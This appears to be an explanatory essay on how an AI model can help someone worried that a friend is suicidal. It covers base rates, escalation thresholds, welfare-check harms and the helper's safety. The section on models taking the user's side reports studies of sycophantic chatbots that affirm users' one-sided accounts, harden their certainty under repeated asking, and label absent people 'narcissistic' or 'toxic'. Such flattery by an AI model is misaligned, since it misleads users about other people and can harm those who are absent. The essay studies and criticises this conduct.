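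Suppose Maya has spent ten minutes asking the model what to say. She still hasn't reached Daniel, and she writes, "OK, I can talk him down, no need to involve anyone."

Her readiness to ring him is good, and the model shouldn't discourage it. But it would be sycophantic to reply that she's got this, because she is predicting success in a conversation that hasn't started, with a man who isn't answering his phone. "Talk him down" also suggests that she plans to persuade him, as the novices without feedback did with their simulated patients, when she would do better to listen. She has also dropped everyone else from the plan.

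A better reply would be:

> Yes, ring him, but first text his brother: "I'm really worried about Daniel. Can you get to him now?" You're half an hour away and he shouldn't be alone. When Daniel answers, ask about suicide, then mostly listen. You don't have to talk him out of anything. If he doesn't pick up, hangs up or says he's hurt himself, call an ambulance. Before you dial, what will you do if he doesn't answer?

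The text to his brother comes first because it takes seconds now and will be much harder to send once she is on the phone. The question at the end takes a few more seconds, but it is worth asking because she has just announced a different plan. If she had written "ok, ringing him now", the model should have let her go without asking.

If she answers "keep trying him", she has missed the step about the ambulance, and the model should repeat only that step. If she insists that she can handle it, arguing about her abilities would waste time. She may have another reason for not involving other people, such as Daniel's request about the police, so the model can ask who she wants to keep out of it. If it's the police, she may still be willing to text his brother.

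## Judging an absent person's state from one account

Almost everything the model knows about Daniel comes from Maya, and what she already thought was going on shaped which facts she typed. She mentioned the dog and the lost job, but she may have left out an argument they had on Sunday, or his habit of turning his phone off at ten. People in Bean and colleagues' study also often left out details because they didn't know which ones mattered.

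The model can't hear tone, so it can't determine whether "thanks for everything" was fond, flat or drunk. It doesn't have Daniel's side of the story, and it has no information about how he usually writes, whether he has been in danger before or, most importantly, what has happened since he sent the text. Maya can fill in some of the history, but only Daniel or someone with him can say how he is now.

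Her account will also mix observation with interpretation. "He gave away his guitar" describes something anyone in the room would have seen, while "He is manipulating me" is a claim about his motives. People in a hurry often type only the interpretation.

| What a helper might type | What the helper saw or heard | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "He's manipulating me" | He said he couldn't go on if she left | He may mean it, even if it also puts pressure on her |
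| "My flatmate is psychotic" | He says the neighbours are poisoning him | Drugs, lack of sleep, a physical illness, or a real feud he is exaggerating |
| "He's beating her up" | Shouting and blows through a wall | She may be hitting him, or someone may be hitting the furniture |
| "He's saying goodbye" | A text about the dog, then silence | A trip, a few drinks, or a clumsy thank-you |

The model can get from the first column to the second by asking "What did he say or do that made you think that?" It should still keep the interpretation, because Maya has known Daniel for years and her unease may come from small changes she would struggle to list. If she says the text "just isn't like him", the model can ask what he would normally have written.

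### How much friends and relatives know

Most of the research on this compares teenagers with their parents. Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Agreement about Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts*, interviewed 5,137 American adolescents aged 11 to 17 and their parents. Half of the parents were unaware of their teenager's suicidal thoughts, and about three-quarters were unaware of recurrent thoughts of death. Also, when parents reported that their child had thought about suicide, 48% of the adolescents denied it.

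Researchers often measure this kind of agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Healio (2019), a medical news site, gives the study's kappas as 0.47 for suicidal thoughts and 0.17 for thoughts about death. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* reports similar figures of 0.43 and 0.24. In that sample, 13.3% of the young people said they had thought of killing themselves. For more than six in ten of that group, the caregiver had said the young person had not.

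Friends and relatives may know more about what someone has done than about what they have thought. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* describes earlier work in which other people's reports of a person's suicide attempts matched the person's own in 81% to 100% of cases. But simple percentages look high when most people have never attempted suicide, because two "no" answers count as agreement. The Latinx caregivers and young people also agreed about 89% of the time on thoughts of suicide, but their kappa was only 0.43.

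Adults who know someone well can tell something about that person's inner state. *The Mediating Role of Depressive Symptoms, Hopelessness, and Perceived Burden*, a study of older people in rural China, compared people's own answers with those of others who knew them. Agreement was fair for depression (0.59, where 1 is perfect) and good for hopelessness (0.68).

None of these studies had a friend judge someone's state on a particular night, but they still suggest that Maya's "he'd have told me if it was that bad" should carry little weight and "he tried to kill himself two years ago" should carry a lot. If Daniel says he is fine, that is better evidence than her guess, but it isn't conclusive.

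A second account can help. Researchers who reconstruct the state of mind of someone who died by suicide usually interview the people who were closest to that person. *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* warns that one informant may not be enough and that informants often contradict one another. Daniel's brother may know things that Maya doesn't, but if he is worried only because she told him about the text, his worry adds no new evidence.

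### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose 10,000 people each have a friend who is worried about them, and 100 of the 10,000 are at acute risk of suicide. A warning sign, such as giving away a treasured possession, appears in 60% of those at acute risk and 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| | Shows the sign | Doesn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
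| At acute risk | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not at acute risk | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Of the 555 people who show the sign, 60 (about 11%) are at acute risk. Many people would guess nearer 60%, because they confuse how often people at risk show the sign with how often people who show the sign are at risk. The group not at risk is so large that the 5% of it who show the sign far outnumber the 60 people at risk who do.

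The sign still raises the estimated risk from 1% to 11%. The odds start at 1 to 99. The sign is 12 times as common among people at acute risk (60% against 5%), so the odds become 12 to 99. A second sign, equally strong and unrelated to the first, would multiply the odds by 12 again, to 144 to 99, or about 59%.

But real signs are usually related. A man who loses his job may sell his guitar to pay the rent and stop answering his friends out of embarrassment, without being suicidal. Maya therefore can't treat the text, the silence and the lost job as independent evidence and multiply them together. The absence of a sign doesn't prove much either, since 40 of the 100 people at acute risk never showed it.

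An 11% chance easily justifies asking. If friends asked all 555 people about suicide, 495 of them would have a slightly awkward conversation, and 60 people in acute danger would have a chance to say so. The question is very unlikely to do harm. An 11% chance doesn't justify certainty, though, since someone who told each person's family "he's suicidal" would be wrong about eight times in nine. How likely the danger must be before someone calls an ambulance also depends on how much harm waiting could do.

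Daniel's friend was worried enough to consult a chatbot near midnight, which may put Daniel in a group with a much higher risk than 1%, but no study has measured that group's risk. We also don't know how many people who aren't suicidal send texts like his, so nobody can say how strong a sign the text is.

Professionals face the same problem. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a pioneer of suicide prevention, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also note that someone can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. The model shouldn't tell Maya that Daniel is "high risk" or "low risk", because that would suggest a precision that even clinicians lack. It can say, "I can't tell from this text, and you can't either, so you need to ask him."

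### Models that take the user's side

Models often fail to leave an ambiguous situation open. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave each of three models 24 short descriptions of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no obvious reason. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the uncertainty in place. The models adopted the user's reading more often when the user described their own situation (13 of 36 replies) than when they described someone else's (7 of 36), but with so few replies the difference could be due to chance.

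Under this strict test, a reply failed if it recommended any action that assumed one reading of the situation, even if it admitted doubt. A helper in a crisis needs a recommendation, so a model can't pass just by listing possibilities. It can recommend steps that make sense under several readings, such as ringing Daniel, who may be suicidal, drunk or packing for a holiday.

Asking again can also make a model sound more certain. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 stories about someone's puzzling behaviour and asked for an explanation four times, adding no new facts. The last request was for a clearer answer, which would be expected to produce firmer replies anyway, but the models' answers were more certain, and kinder about the user, when that request followed the other three than when it came first. If Maya types "do you think he's OK?"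 four times, the fourth answer should be no more confident than the first unless she has learned something in between.

Models also tend to take the user's side in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

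In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or disagreed with them. Those it sided with rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, the effects were larger, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a reply that disagreed with them, compared with 50% after one that agreed. The model's agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

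These experiments had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the disagreeing model making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable model with a neutral one. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single chat with the agreeable model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In another, people who used the agreeable model for three weeks were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

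There is good evidence that an agreeable model can make people surer of themselves, and weaker evidence that it makes them think worse of someone else. Maya isn't in a dispute with Daniel, so these results may hardly apply to her. They matter more for a woman who writes that her ex-husband's suicide threats are "just a tactic", because she is asking both whether his life is at risk and who is right in their quarrel.

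Warning users doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, put banners above a similar chat for some of their 2,610 participants. People trusted the chatbot less if a banner said it might agree with them even when they were wrong. But they felt just as much in the right afterwards and were no more willing to make amends.

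Training may do more. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all personal guidance conversations. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18% against 9%). Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, and its rate on relationship questions was half that of the previous version. Other things had changed between the two versions, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

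### What a label does to the person who isn't there

When a model agrees that someone is "manipulative" or "attention-seeking", the label can change how the helper treats that person. If the woman believes that her ex-husband is manipulating her, she may take his next threat as more manipulation and not check on him. She would also struggle to notice her mistake, because the more distressed he sounded, the more manipulative he would seem. Similarly, if the student thinks of his flatmate as "psychotic", he may stop listening and miss a complaint about a real stomach ache.

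In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify and summarise 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. When Claude risked giving users a distorted picture of reality, the distortion most often concerned what someone else was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "narcissistic", "toxic" or "abusive", and users ended relationships based on its verdicts. Severe distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

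The researchers also had only the users' accounts, so they can't say how many of those partners were abusive. Some surely were, and a woman whose partner hits her may need to hear that this is abuse. The model can name the act and say "Hitting you is abuse, and you can get help," which relies only on what she reported. Calling him a narcissist would mean diagnosing a man it has never spoken to.

About the ex-husband, the model could write, "He may be trying to pressure you, and he may also be in danger. You don't have to go back to him to take the threat seriously. Someone else can check on him." That gives her something to do without having to decide what his motives are.

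### When the story isn't what it seems

The way someone frames a request can change how a model responds. A person who is suicidal may ask about "a friend" because it is easier to say. Most people who ask about a friend really do have one, and a model that treats them all as suspects would insult them and waste their time. It can write a reply that is safe either way:

> Ask him directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If he says yes, stay with him and contact a crisis line together. If he has hurt himself or is about to, call an ambulance. If any of this is true of you too, you can tell me, and the crisis line is there for you as well.

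A real helper loses nothing by reading the last sentence. The reply also leaves out anything that would be dangerous if the friend were actually the user, such as details about ways of dying. A helper doesn't need those details to know what to say and whom to call.

Other users may want to control the person they say they are worried about. Suppose a man writes that his ex-girlfriend has blocked him, that she is "not in her right mind", and that he has to find out where she is staying before she does something stupid. He may be frightened for her, or she may be hiding from him. The model could reply:

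> If you think she's in danger tonight, I'd call the emergency services, tell them what she said and when, and ask them to check on her. You could also ask a friend or relative she trusts to contact her. I can't help you find her address, but they can make sure she's safe without you going there.

If he is sincere, someone still checks on her, though perhaps later than he could have, and if he isn't, he doesn't get her address. The model can't rule out that a dishonest man will make a false report to harass her, but by telling him to report only what she said and when, it at least doesn't help him make the story sound worse.

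A user may also want to discredit someone. For example, he might ask for a statement that his wife is mentally unstable just before a custody hearing. The model can help him write down what he saw, with dates, and leave out any diagnosis. This serves an honest father well, since a court will want the facts.

Finally, there may be no crisis. Daniel may have clumsily asked Maya to look after the dog while he visits his mother, then gone to bed early. It helps if she has passed on only what she knows, such as "He sent me this at eleven and isn't answering," which will still be true tomorrow. If she has told people "Daniel's suicidal," she may be wrong, and they could go on believing it for months.

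### Which questions to ask first

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four models advise AI-simulated relatives of people just diagnosed with dementia. All four wrote more than the relatives did and offered solutions before they had explored the situation. None of the relatives faced an emergency where minutes could decide whether someone lived. In that kind of emergency, the model has to give the helper a first step before it asks anything, but it still needs to ask something soon after.

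A question is worth a helper's time only if different answers would lead to different advice. "How long have you two been friends?" sounds caring, but the answer would hardly change the advice. The table lists the most useful questions roughly in order of how much their answers would change it.

| Question | How the answer changes the advice | What Maya has said |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone hurt, or about to be? | If yes, she calls the emergency number and everything else waits | She can't know until someone reaches him |
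| Where is he, and who is with him or nearby? | It decides who can check on him soonest | He lives 30 minutes from her, but she hasn't said whether he is at home or alone |
| What exactly did he say or do, and when? | It separates facts from guesses, and shows how long he may have been in danger | She has given his words but not the time |
| Has he attempted suicide before, or talked about it? | A past attempt makes the same text more worrying | Nothing |
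| Is there an ordinary explanation? | A trip could make the text look harmless | Nothing |

The man who hears blows through the wall has already answered the first question, so the model should tell him to phone for help without asking him anything else.

Maya has answered parts of the second and third questions, so the model shouldn't ask for those again. It also shouldn't send her the whole list. She should ring Daniel first, because if he picks up, he can tell her more than she can tell the model.

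If he doesn't pick up, the model can save time by turning a question into a condition. "Was he planning to go away?" keeps her in the chat while she types an answer. Instead, the model could write:

> Ring the emergency number now, unless you know he's away or had an ordinary reason to send that text. Read them the text word for word, and tell them when he sent it and where he's likely to be. If he has ever tried to kill himself, tell them that too.

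If the helper replies "he's probably just asleep", she is guessing. The AI can tell her that he may well be asleep, but that she should still make the call.

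## Urgency and when to call emergency services

If Daniel has hurt himself, an ambulance crew may be the only people who can save his life, but if he is just asleep, they will wake him for nothing. Maya may know no more in an hour than she does now, so she needs a way to decide how much disruption a worrying text justifies.

### What makes a risk imminent

Imminent risk is about timing as well as severity. A woman who has thought about suicide every day for years may not be at imminent risk tonight, while a man who seemed fine last week may be.

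Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline consider a person's desire to die, their intent and their ability to act on it, along with "buffers", such as a reason to live or a friend in the next room. Some services start with a few direct questions. The Australian telehealth service in *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers* asked callers whether they were thinking of suicide, had a plan and had the means available. It classified callers who answered yes to all three as being at imminent risk.

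Counsellors also need to know when the person intends to act and what they have already done. The Lifeline uses "attempt in progress" for anything the person has done to end their life, and for anything they have done that could kill them, whatever they intended. Someone who has done something that could kill them needs an ambulance, even if they now want to live.

Maya knows almost none of this about Daniel. His request about the dog suggests he won't be there to feed it, which hints at timing, but someone going on holiday could ask the same thing.

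Trained people also differ on when to call emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) reviews data from the US network that became 988. In 2007, one crisis centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. The centres may have had different callers, but *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* found that three British helplines had different thresholds too. Drapeau, who works for the organisation that runs 988, cites a psychiatrist's complaint that the word "imminence" implies a certainty that doesn't exist.

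Nobody can predict suicide well for an individual. Robert Litman expected three or four deaths among every hundred high-risk people. Spread evenly over two years, that would be a chance of about one in 20,000 on any one night. But risk can rise and fall within hours, so a helper can learn more about tonight from what has changed today than from a risk label. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a "low-risk" person may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and a "high-risk" person who is no longer in distress may suffer from treatment they don't need.

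### The ladder of responses

A helper has roughly five options, each of which usually involves more outsiders and leaves the absent person with less control than the one before:

1. Contact the person.
2. Send someone nearby whom they trust.
3. Call a crisis line for advice.
4. Ask for a mobile crisis team.
5. Call the emergency services.

Helpers can start with whichever step fits the situation. The man who hears blows through the wall should call the emergency number straight away. The student whose flatmate is frightened but calm could start with a crisis line. Maya can take several steps almost at once, for example by texting Daniel's brother while she waits for Daniel to pick up.

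If Daniel answers, he may be able to choose who comes. If he first says there is nobody, Maya shouldn't take that as final. A survivor interviewed by Owens and colleagues had told a stranger that there was nobody she could ring. When the stranger asked whether she had children, she brought out a photo of her six grandchildren and then agreed to contact one of her daughters.

A mobile crisis team is useful when someone needs a visit but not necessarily an ambulance or a police officer. NRI (2025), an American mental health research institute, reports that for every 100 people who contacted the crisis centre in one US state, staff resolved 78 cases themselves and needed a team for 21. The teams resolved 72% of their cases without more intensive services. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how people were doing a week later, and the teams may not have seen the most dangerous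 cases.

Many places have no such team, or none that works at midnight. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) warns that American states may struggle to sustain these local services as budgets tighten. Maya should therefore ask how soon a team could reach Daniel, and call an ambulance if it can't get there until tomorrow.

### How likely does the danger have to be?

People often feel that they should be fairly sure before they call for help. A simple rule shows why this is too cautious for some steps and about right for others. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

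*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The values below are invented. Only their relative sizes matter.

| Step | Benefit if Daniel is in danger (*B*) | Cost if he isn't (*C*) | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him directly about suicide | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Ask his brother to go round | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Send an ambulance | 80 | 8 | 9% |
| Send the police | 80 | 20 | 20% |

Asking has so little downside that a slight suspicion justifies it. A police visit may help much more, but the probability that Daniel is in danger must be ten times higher to justify one, because a visit can do much more damage if he is fine.

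The estimate changes as Maya learns more. Suppose the text alone puts Daniel's risk at 11%, the figure from the earlier invented example of a warning sign. She rings three times and he doesn't answer. Many people who are well don't answer at midnight, so suppose silence is only three times as common among people in danger as among people who are safe. The odds rise from 11:89 to 33:89, or about 27%, which is enough to call an ambulance and, on these values, the police.

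If a friend then told her that Daniel had described a plan for tonight, the estimate would rise much further. If such a report is 20 times as common among people in danger as among people who aren't, it would raise the odds of danger from 11:89 to 220:89, or about 71%, even without counting the silence.

Or he might pick up, laugh, and say he is going to his mother's in the morning. If people who are safe are four times as likely to answer like that as people who aren't, the estimate falls to 3%. That is too low to call an ambulance but still above 2%, so Maya should ask him about suicide before she says goodnight.

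The rule leaves out a good deal:

- It compares each step with doing nothing. If Daniel's brother is five minutes away and has a key, the police may add only 10 points of benefit instead of 80, and the threshold for sending them rises to 67%.
- Costs differ between people. If police officers have injured Daniel before, a visit might cost 60, which would raise the threshold to 43%.
- A police visit can also harm someone who really is suicidal, so *B* should be the benefit after subtracting that harm.
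- Waiting for better evidence has a cost of its own, because help may arrive too late.
- Maya or the model picks the numbers, but Daniel bears most of the consequences. He has asked her not to call the police, and it isn't obvious that his wish is just another cost to add up.

A model shouldn't ask Maya for a percentage or do this arithmetic in front of her. The rule is more useful to the people who decide how the model should behave, because it explains why the model can recommend a phone call on little evidence but should have more evidence before it recommends involving the police.

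### What crisis lines do when a friend calls

Gould and colleagues studied 172 calls to counsellors from friends or relatives of someone at imminent risk. In 171 of them, the counsellor, the caller or both took or agreed to at least one step. Some callers agreed to keep watch on the person (18), talk to them (13), take them to hospital (12), involve someone else (12) or remove things they could use to harm themselves (8).

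Someone contacted the emergency services in 58% of the calls, and in another 41% the counsellor and caller used only gentler measures. When people at imminent risk rang on their own behalf, the emergency services were contacted less often, in about 46% of calls. One likely reason is that a counsellor can calm the person directly. Gould and Lake's *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* reports that counsellors got the person to help keep themselves safe in 76% of 491 such calls.

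Counsellors and callers were more likely to contact the emergency services when they couldn't rule out an attempt. One of them did so 81% of the time when an attempt was in progress, 67% when they couldn't tell, and 37% when they had ruled one out. They also did so more often when the caller was a friend (71%) than a relative (43%), perhaps partly because relatives had more often seen the person face to face. Maya is a friend, she hasn't seen Daniel, and she can't rule out an attempt. In most calls like hers, someone contacted the emergency services. But the researchers couldn't follow anyone up, so the study doesn't show whether those decisions were right.

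The 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to look for the least invasive option and to send help without consent only as a last resort. It also advises centres to have a supervisor review each dispatch afterwards. Drapeau reports that, historically, fewer than 2% of the Lifeline's calls have involved the emergency services. This may reassure someone who wants to talk about their own feelings, but it doesn't fit Maya, who would be calling about someone else. Across 163 centres between April and September 2021, third parties made 4,649 calls about someone at imminent risk, and 48% of them led to a dispatch. In 28% the person had not consented, in 16% they had, and in the rest responders couldn't find them. A smaller set of centres had an overall rate of 39%. The centres recorded this data inconsistently, so the figures are rough.

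The model should tell Maya that if she calls a crisis line, the counsellor may send someone, with or without Daniel's agreement. A crisis line is a good choice when she has reached him and doesn't know what to do next, or when she is worried but nothing suggests danger tonight. If she thinks he may already be hurt, she should ring the emergency number herself. According to NENA, the American association for emergency call centres, the 988 crisis line can't transfer a call directly to 911, so the counsellor has to relay everything she has said.

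### The case for sending help without consent

An emergency crew can get through a locked door, treat an injury and take someone to hospital, and it may be much closer than a friend who is half an hour away. If Daniel has already hurt himself, a sensitive conversation can't replace that help. If the visit turns out to be a mistake, he may have a bad night, lose some money and trust Maya less, but he will be alive.

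The wish to die also often passes. In a 2024 statement on police involvement, the 988 Lifeline defends acting without consent by arguing that suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying until the end, that acute distress stops them from seeing other ways out, and that psychosis, alcohol or drugs can further impair their judgement. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites research suggesting that most people who die by suicide planned it only briefly. If so, keeping someone safe for a few hours may be enough to get them through the period of greatest danger.

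Crisis services have also made the opposite mistake of doing too little. Drapeau describes a study in which Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to an earlier American network in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to only six of them and started no rescue in ten. Those results led to the Lifeline's guidelines on imminent risk.

### What a welfare check can cost

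Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of deaths and injuries during welfare checks, so it is hard to say how dangerous they are. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports, using data from December 2022, that mental illness or a substance use disorder was present in 21% of deaths involving American police, while at most 5% of people have a serious and persistent mental illness. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 21% also includes people with addictions. Neither figure measures how many visits end peacefully. Still, *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites several studies in which 911 calls about mental health crises led to arrests, injuries and shootings.

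The 988 Lifeline itself acknowledges most of the objections. It requires centres to teach counsellors that officers carry weapons and that encounters with people in distress have ended in death. The training also covers police discrimination against Black and Indigenous people, other people of colour, LGBTQ people and disabled people. A visit can reveal a young person's sexuality to their parents or provoke a violent partner. In the United States, the person may also be billed for the ambulance and hospital, which would be especially hard on someone like Daniel, who has just lost his job.

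People who have been through a forced intervention describe shame and lasting consequences. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, interviewed a Black veteran in his twenties who used to ring the Lifeline when work became stressful. A lawyer said that what happened after he contacted it could keep him from getting a security clearance in the future. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) explains how a phone company can switch on every location sensor in a caller's phone, including ones the caller had turned off. This could feel like a betrayal to someone who rang a confidential service.

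Fear of the police may also stop people from asking for help. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. If a police visit terrifies Daniel tonight, he may not text anyone next time.

None of these objections justifies leaving an unconscious man without an ambulance. They matter most when the danger is uncertain and someone less frightening could get there just as fast. They also support asking for an ambulance or a mental health team first, and mentioning the police only if there is a weapon, violence or no other way in. But the model should warn the helper that she can't always control who comes.

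### What happens after the hospital door

A call can also end in involuntary hospitalisation, where doctors keep someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Emanuel and colleagues studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where friends and relatives made almost half of the requests that led to an evaluation. A relative rings a hotline, and if an official approves the request, the police take the person to an emergency department. A doctor there can order a stay of up to five days.

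Researchers can't simply compare people who stayed in hospital with people who went home, because doctors presumably keep the ones who seem most at risk. Emanuel and colleagues instead relied on the fact that whichever doctor was free took the next patient. Some doctors hospitalised far more of their patients than others, from about 64% near the bottom of the range to 93% near the top, so similar patients got different decisions depending on which doctor they happened to see.

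The study covered 16,630 evaluations of adults under 65 from 2014 to 2023, counting only each person's first. For an estimated 43% of them, the decision was a judgement call that could have gone either way with a different doctor. The results apply only to this group:

| Within three months of the evaluation | If sent home | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
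| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Hospitalisation nearly doubled both. It also reduced earnings and made people more likely to need a homeless shelter, and the researchers found no sign that it got more people into continuing care. Losing a job or a home may explain part of the harm.

This is strong evidence against hospitalising people in borderline cases, at least in that county. It can't show whether hospitalisation helps people whom every doctor would hospitalise, who may include those in most danger. The measure of deaths also combines suicides with accidental overdoses.

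The study doesn't show that Maya shouldn't call. Everyone in it had already reached a hospital, including those the doctors sent home, so it compared two things that can happen after a call, rather than calling with not calling. The results suggest that if Daniel is safe and willing to accept help, he may be better off with a plan, his brother on the sofa and an appointment in the morning than with a hospital stay he didn't agree to.

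### When the police may not come

In England, the police may decline to visit, because under a policy called Right Care, Right Person they hand over many mental health calls to health and social services. They are still supposed to respond to a real and immediate risk to life. The King's Fund's *Managing risk in the community* explains that Humberside Police developed the approach and that ministers, police leaders and the NHS agreed in July 2023 to adopt it across England. Each chief constable decides how much of it to use, according to a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026).

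The same minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in another answer that the policy saved about 370,000 police hours a year across five forces, according to Parallel Parliament. The figure comes from a government evaluation published in December 2024. The saved hours could mean that a nurse came instead of an officer or that nobody came.

There are signs of both. Community Care's *AMHPs voice safety concerns over police withdrawal from mental health incidents* reports that the evaluation found health and social care services struggling with the extra work. In some areas, the specialists who assess people for detention under the Mental Health Act had started visiting in pairs because no officer would go with them. Inner Temple Library's *Should police be turning up at all* (2026) summarises research in one English police force, where officers still sometimes step in.

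The policy has also failed people, as its critics feared. Weightmans' *Is it the police's role to respond to mental health incidents* quotes a coroner who warned Durham Constabulary in May 2025 of a danger of further deaths. The police had refused to attend even though a relative told them the risk was real and immediate. Nobody has yet published a full evaluation of what happens to the people the police no longer visit.

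Right Care, Right Person addresses many of the objections to police visits, but it only works if someone else goes instead. If Maya is in England, the model should tell her to ask for an ambulance, explain why she thinks Daniel's life may be in danger now, and stay on the line until she knows who is going to him. If nobody is going, she should ask what to do next and get his brother or a neighbour to go to his door.

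### What to tell the call handler

Before Maya dials, the model could write:

> Give Daniel's address first, with the flat number and how to get in. Read out his text, and say when he sent it and how many times you've rung him since. Tell them he lost his job last month. Mention any weapons you know of, anything that makes it hard for him to talk to strangers, and the dog. If you don't know something, say so. Ask for an ambulance, and ask whether a mental health team can come.

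Maya should give the address first so that the crew can set off even if the call drops. Georgetown CCF's *In-State Call Answer Rates for 988 Lifeline* explains that 988 often sends callers to the centre nearest to them, which may not be the one nearest to the person in danger, so she should say immediately if Daniel lives in another region. She should also suggest where else he might be, such as in his car.

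She should give the call handler facts rather than theories, because a theory such as "he's having a breakdown" could bring the wrong response. Accuracy matters most with weapons. If she doesn't mention a weapon she knows about, the crew could walk into danger, but if she guesses that he has one, armed officers may arrive expecting a fight.

The helper can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by telling emergency services about the person's communication needs and fears. A deaf man won't respond to shouted orders, an autistic man may pull away when touched, and someone who believes the neighbours are poisoning him may be terrified of strangers at the door. The helper can also name someone the person trusts. In the United States, she should mention any psychiatric advance directive she knows of, which is a legal document setting out how the person wants to be treated in a crisis.

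Maya should keep her phone free and ask for a reference number. She may need it if she rings back, and 988 centres use such numbers to find out whether responders reached the person.

### How the advice changes between countries

The conversation often doesn't show which country the helper is in, and the person in crisis may be in a different one. A wrong emergency number delays help. If the country is clear, the model should give the number, such as 911 in the United States, 999 in Britain or 000 in Australia. If it isn't, the model can write "your emergency number", which most adults know, and ask about the country at the end of the message so that it can find the right crisis line. If Daniel is abroad, her local emergency services may not be able to send anyone, so she needs a number that reaches the services where he is.

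The order of the steps can also depend on local conditions. Where ambulances take hours, a neighbour with a car may be the fastest way to a hospital. Where an emergency call will leave the person with a large bill, the helper should still call if the person may be hurt, but has more reason to try a relative first when the danger is doubtful. Some countries still treat attempted suicide as a crime, and a call to the police there could lead to prosecution. The model should therefore suggest a doctor, an ambulance or a trusted relative instead, wherever one can reach the person in time.

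## Danger and strain for the helper

Maya will probably want to drive over to Daniel even with an ambulance on its way. She would be driving at midnight, frightened, to a flat where she may find him hurt or dead. The model should also take her welfare into account, because she is acting on its advice and Daniel would be worse off if she crashed on the way.

First aid courses teach people to check for danger before they approach anyone. A rescuer who gets hurt becomes another casualty and can no longer help the first.

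*Drowning for love* (Franklin and Pearn, 2011) describes people who died trying to save a child as becoming the victim instead of the rescuer. *The Impulse to Rescue* (Pearn and Franklin, 2012) identified 103 people who drowned over 18 years while attempting a rescue. Two-thirds were related to the person in trouble, half were visitors who didn't know the water, and none had professional training in water rescue. The person they were trying to save survived in 74% of cases.

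These counts leave out every rescuer who lived, so they can't show how risky a rescue is. *Dying to help* (Lawes, Rijksen and colleagues, 2020) cites an Australian survey in which 23% of respondents had carried out a water rescue. About five rescuers drown in Australia each year, so most evidently survive. But of the 67 who died on the Australian coast between 2004 and 2019, 97% had taken nothing that floats. A father is unlikely to obey a model that tells him not to go in after his daughter, but he might throw her something that floats, or take it with him.

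Maya can ask someone else to drive or, if nobody can, stay off her phone while driving. If she arrives before the crew, she should ring the emergency number again before she goes in, so that someone can tell her what to do if Daniel is hurt. If she knows he has a weapon, she should wait outside.

### Stepping into a fight

Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, looked for attacks on bystanders in 93 of the recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Of the 337 people who only tried to calm things down, 12 (3.6%) were physically attacked, nearly always with a single hit or a few shoves. One of the 602 people who stayed out of it was also attacked. People who knew someone in the conflict seemed to run a higher risk than strangers (about 5% against 2%), but this partly depended on how the researchers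 defined knowing someone. The severity of the fight made no detectable difference to the risk.

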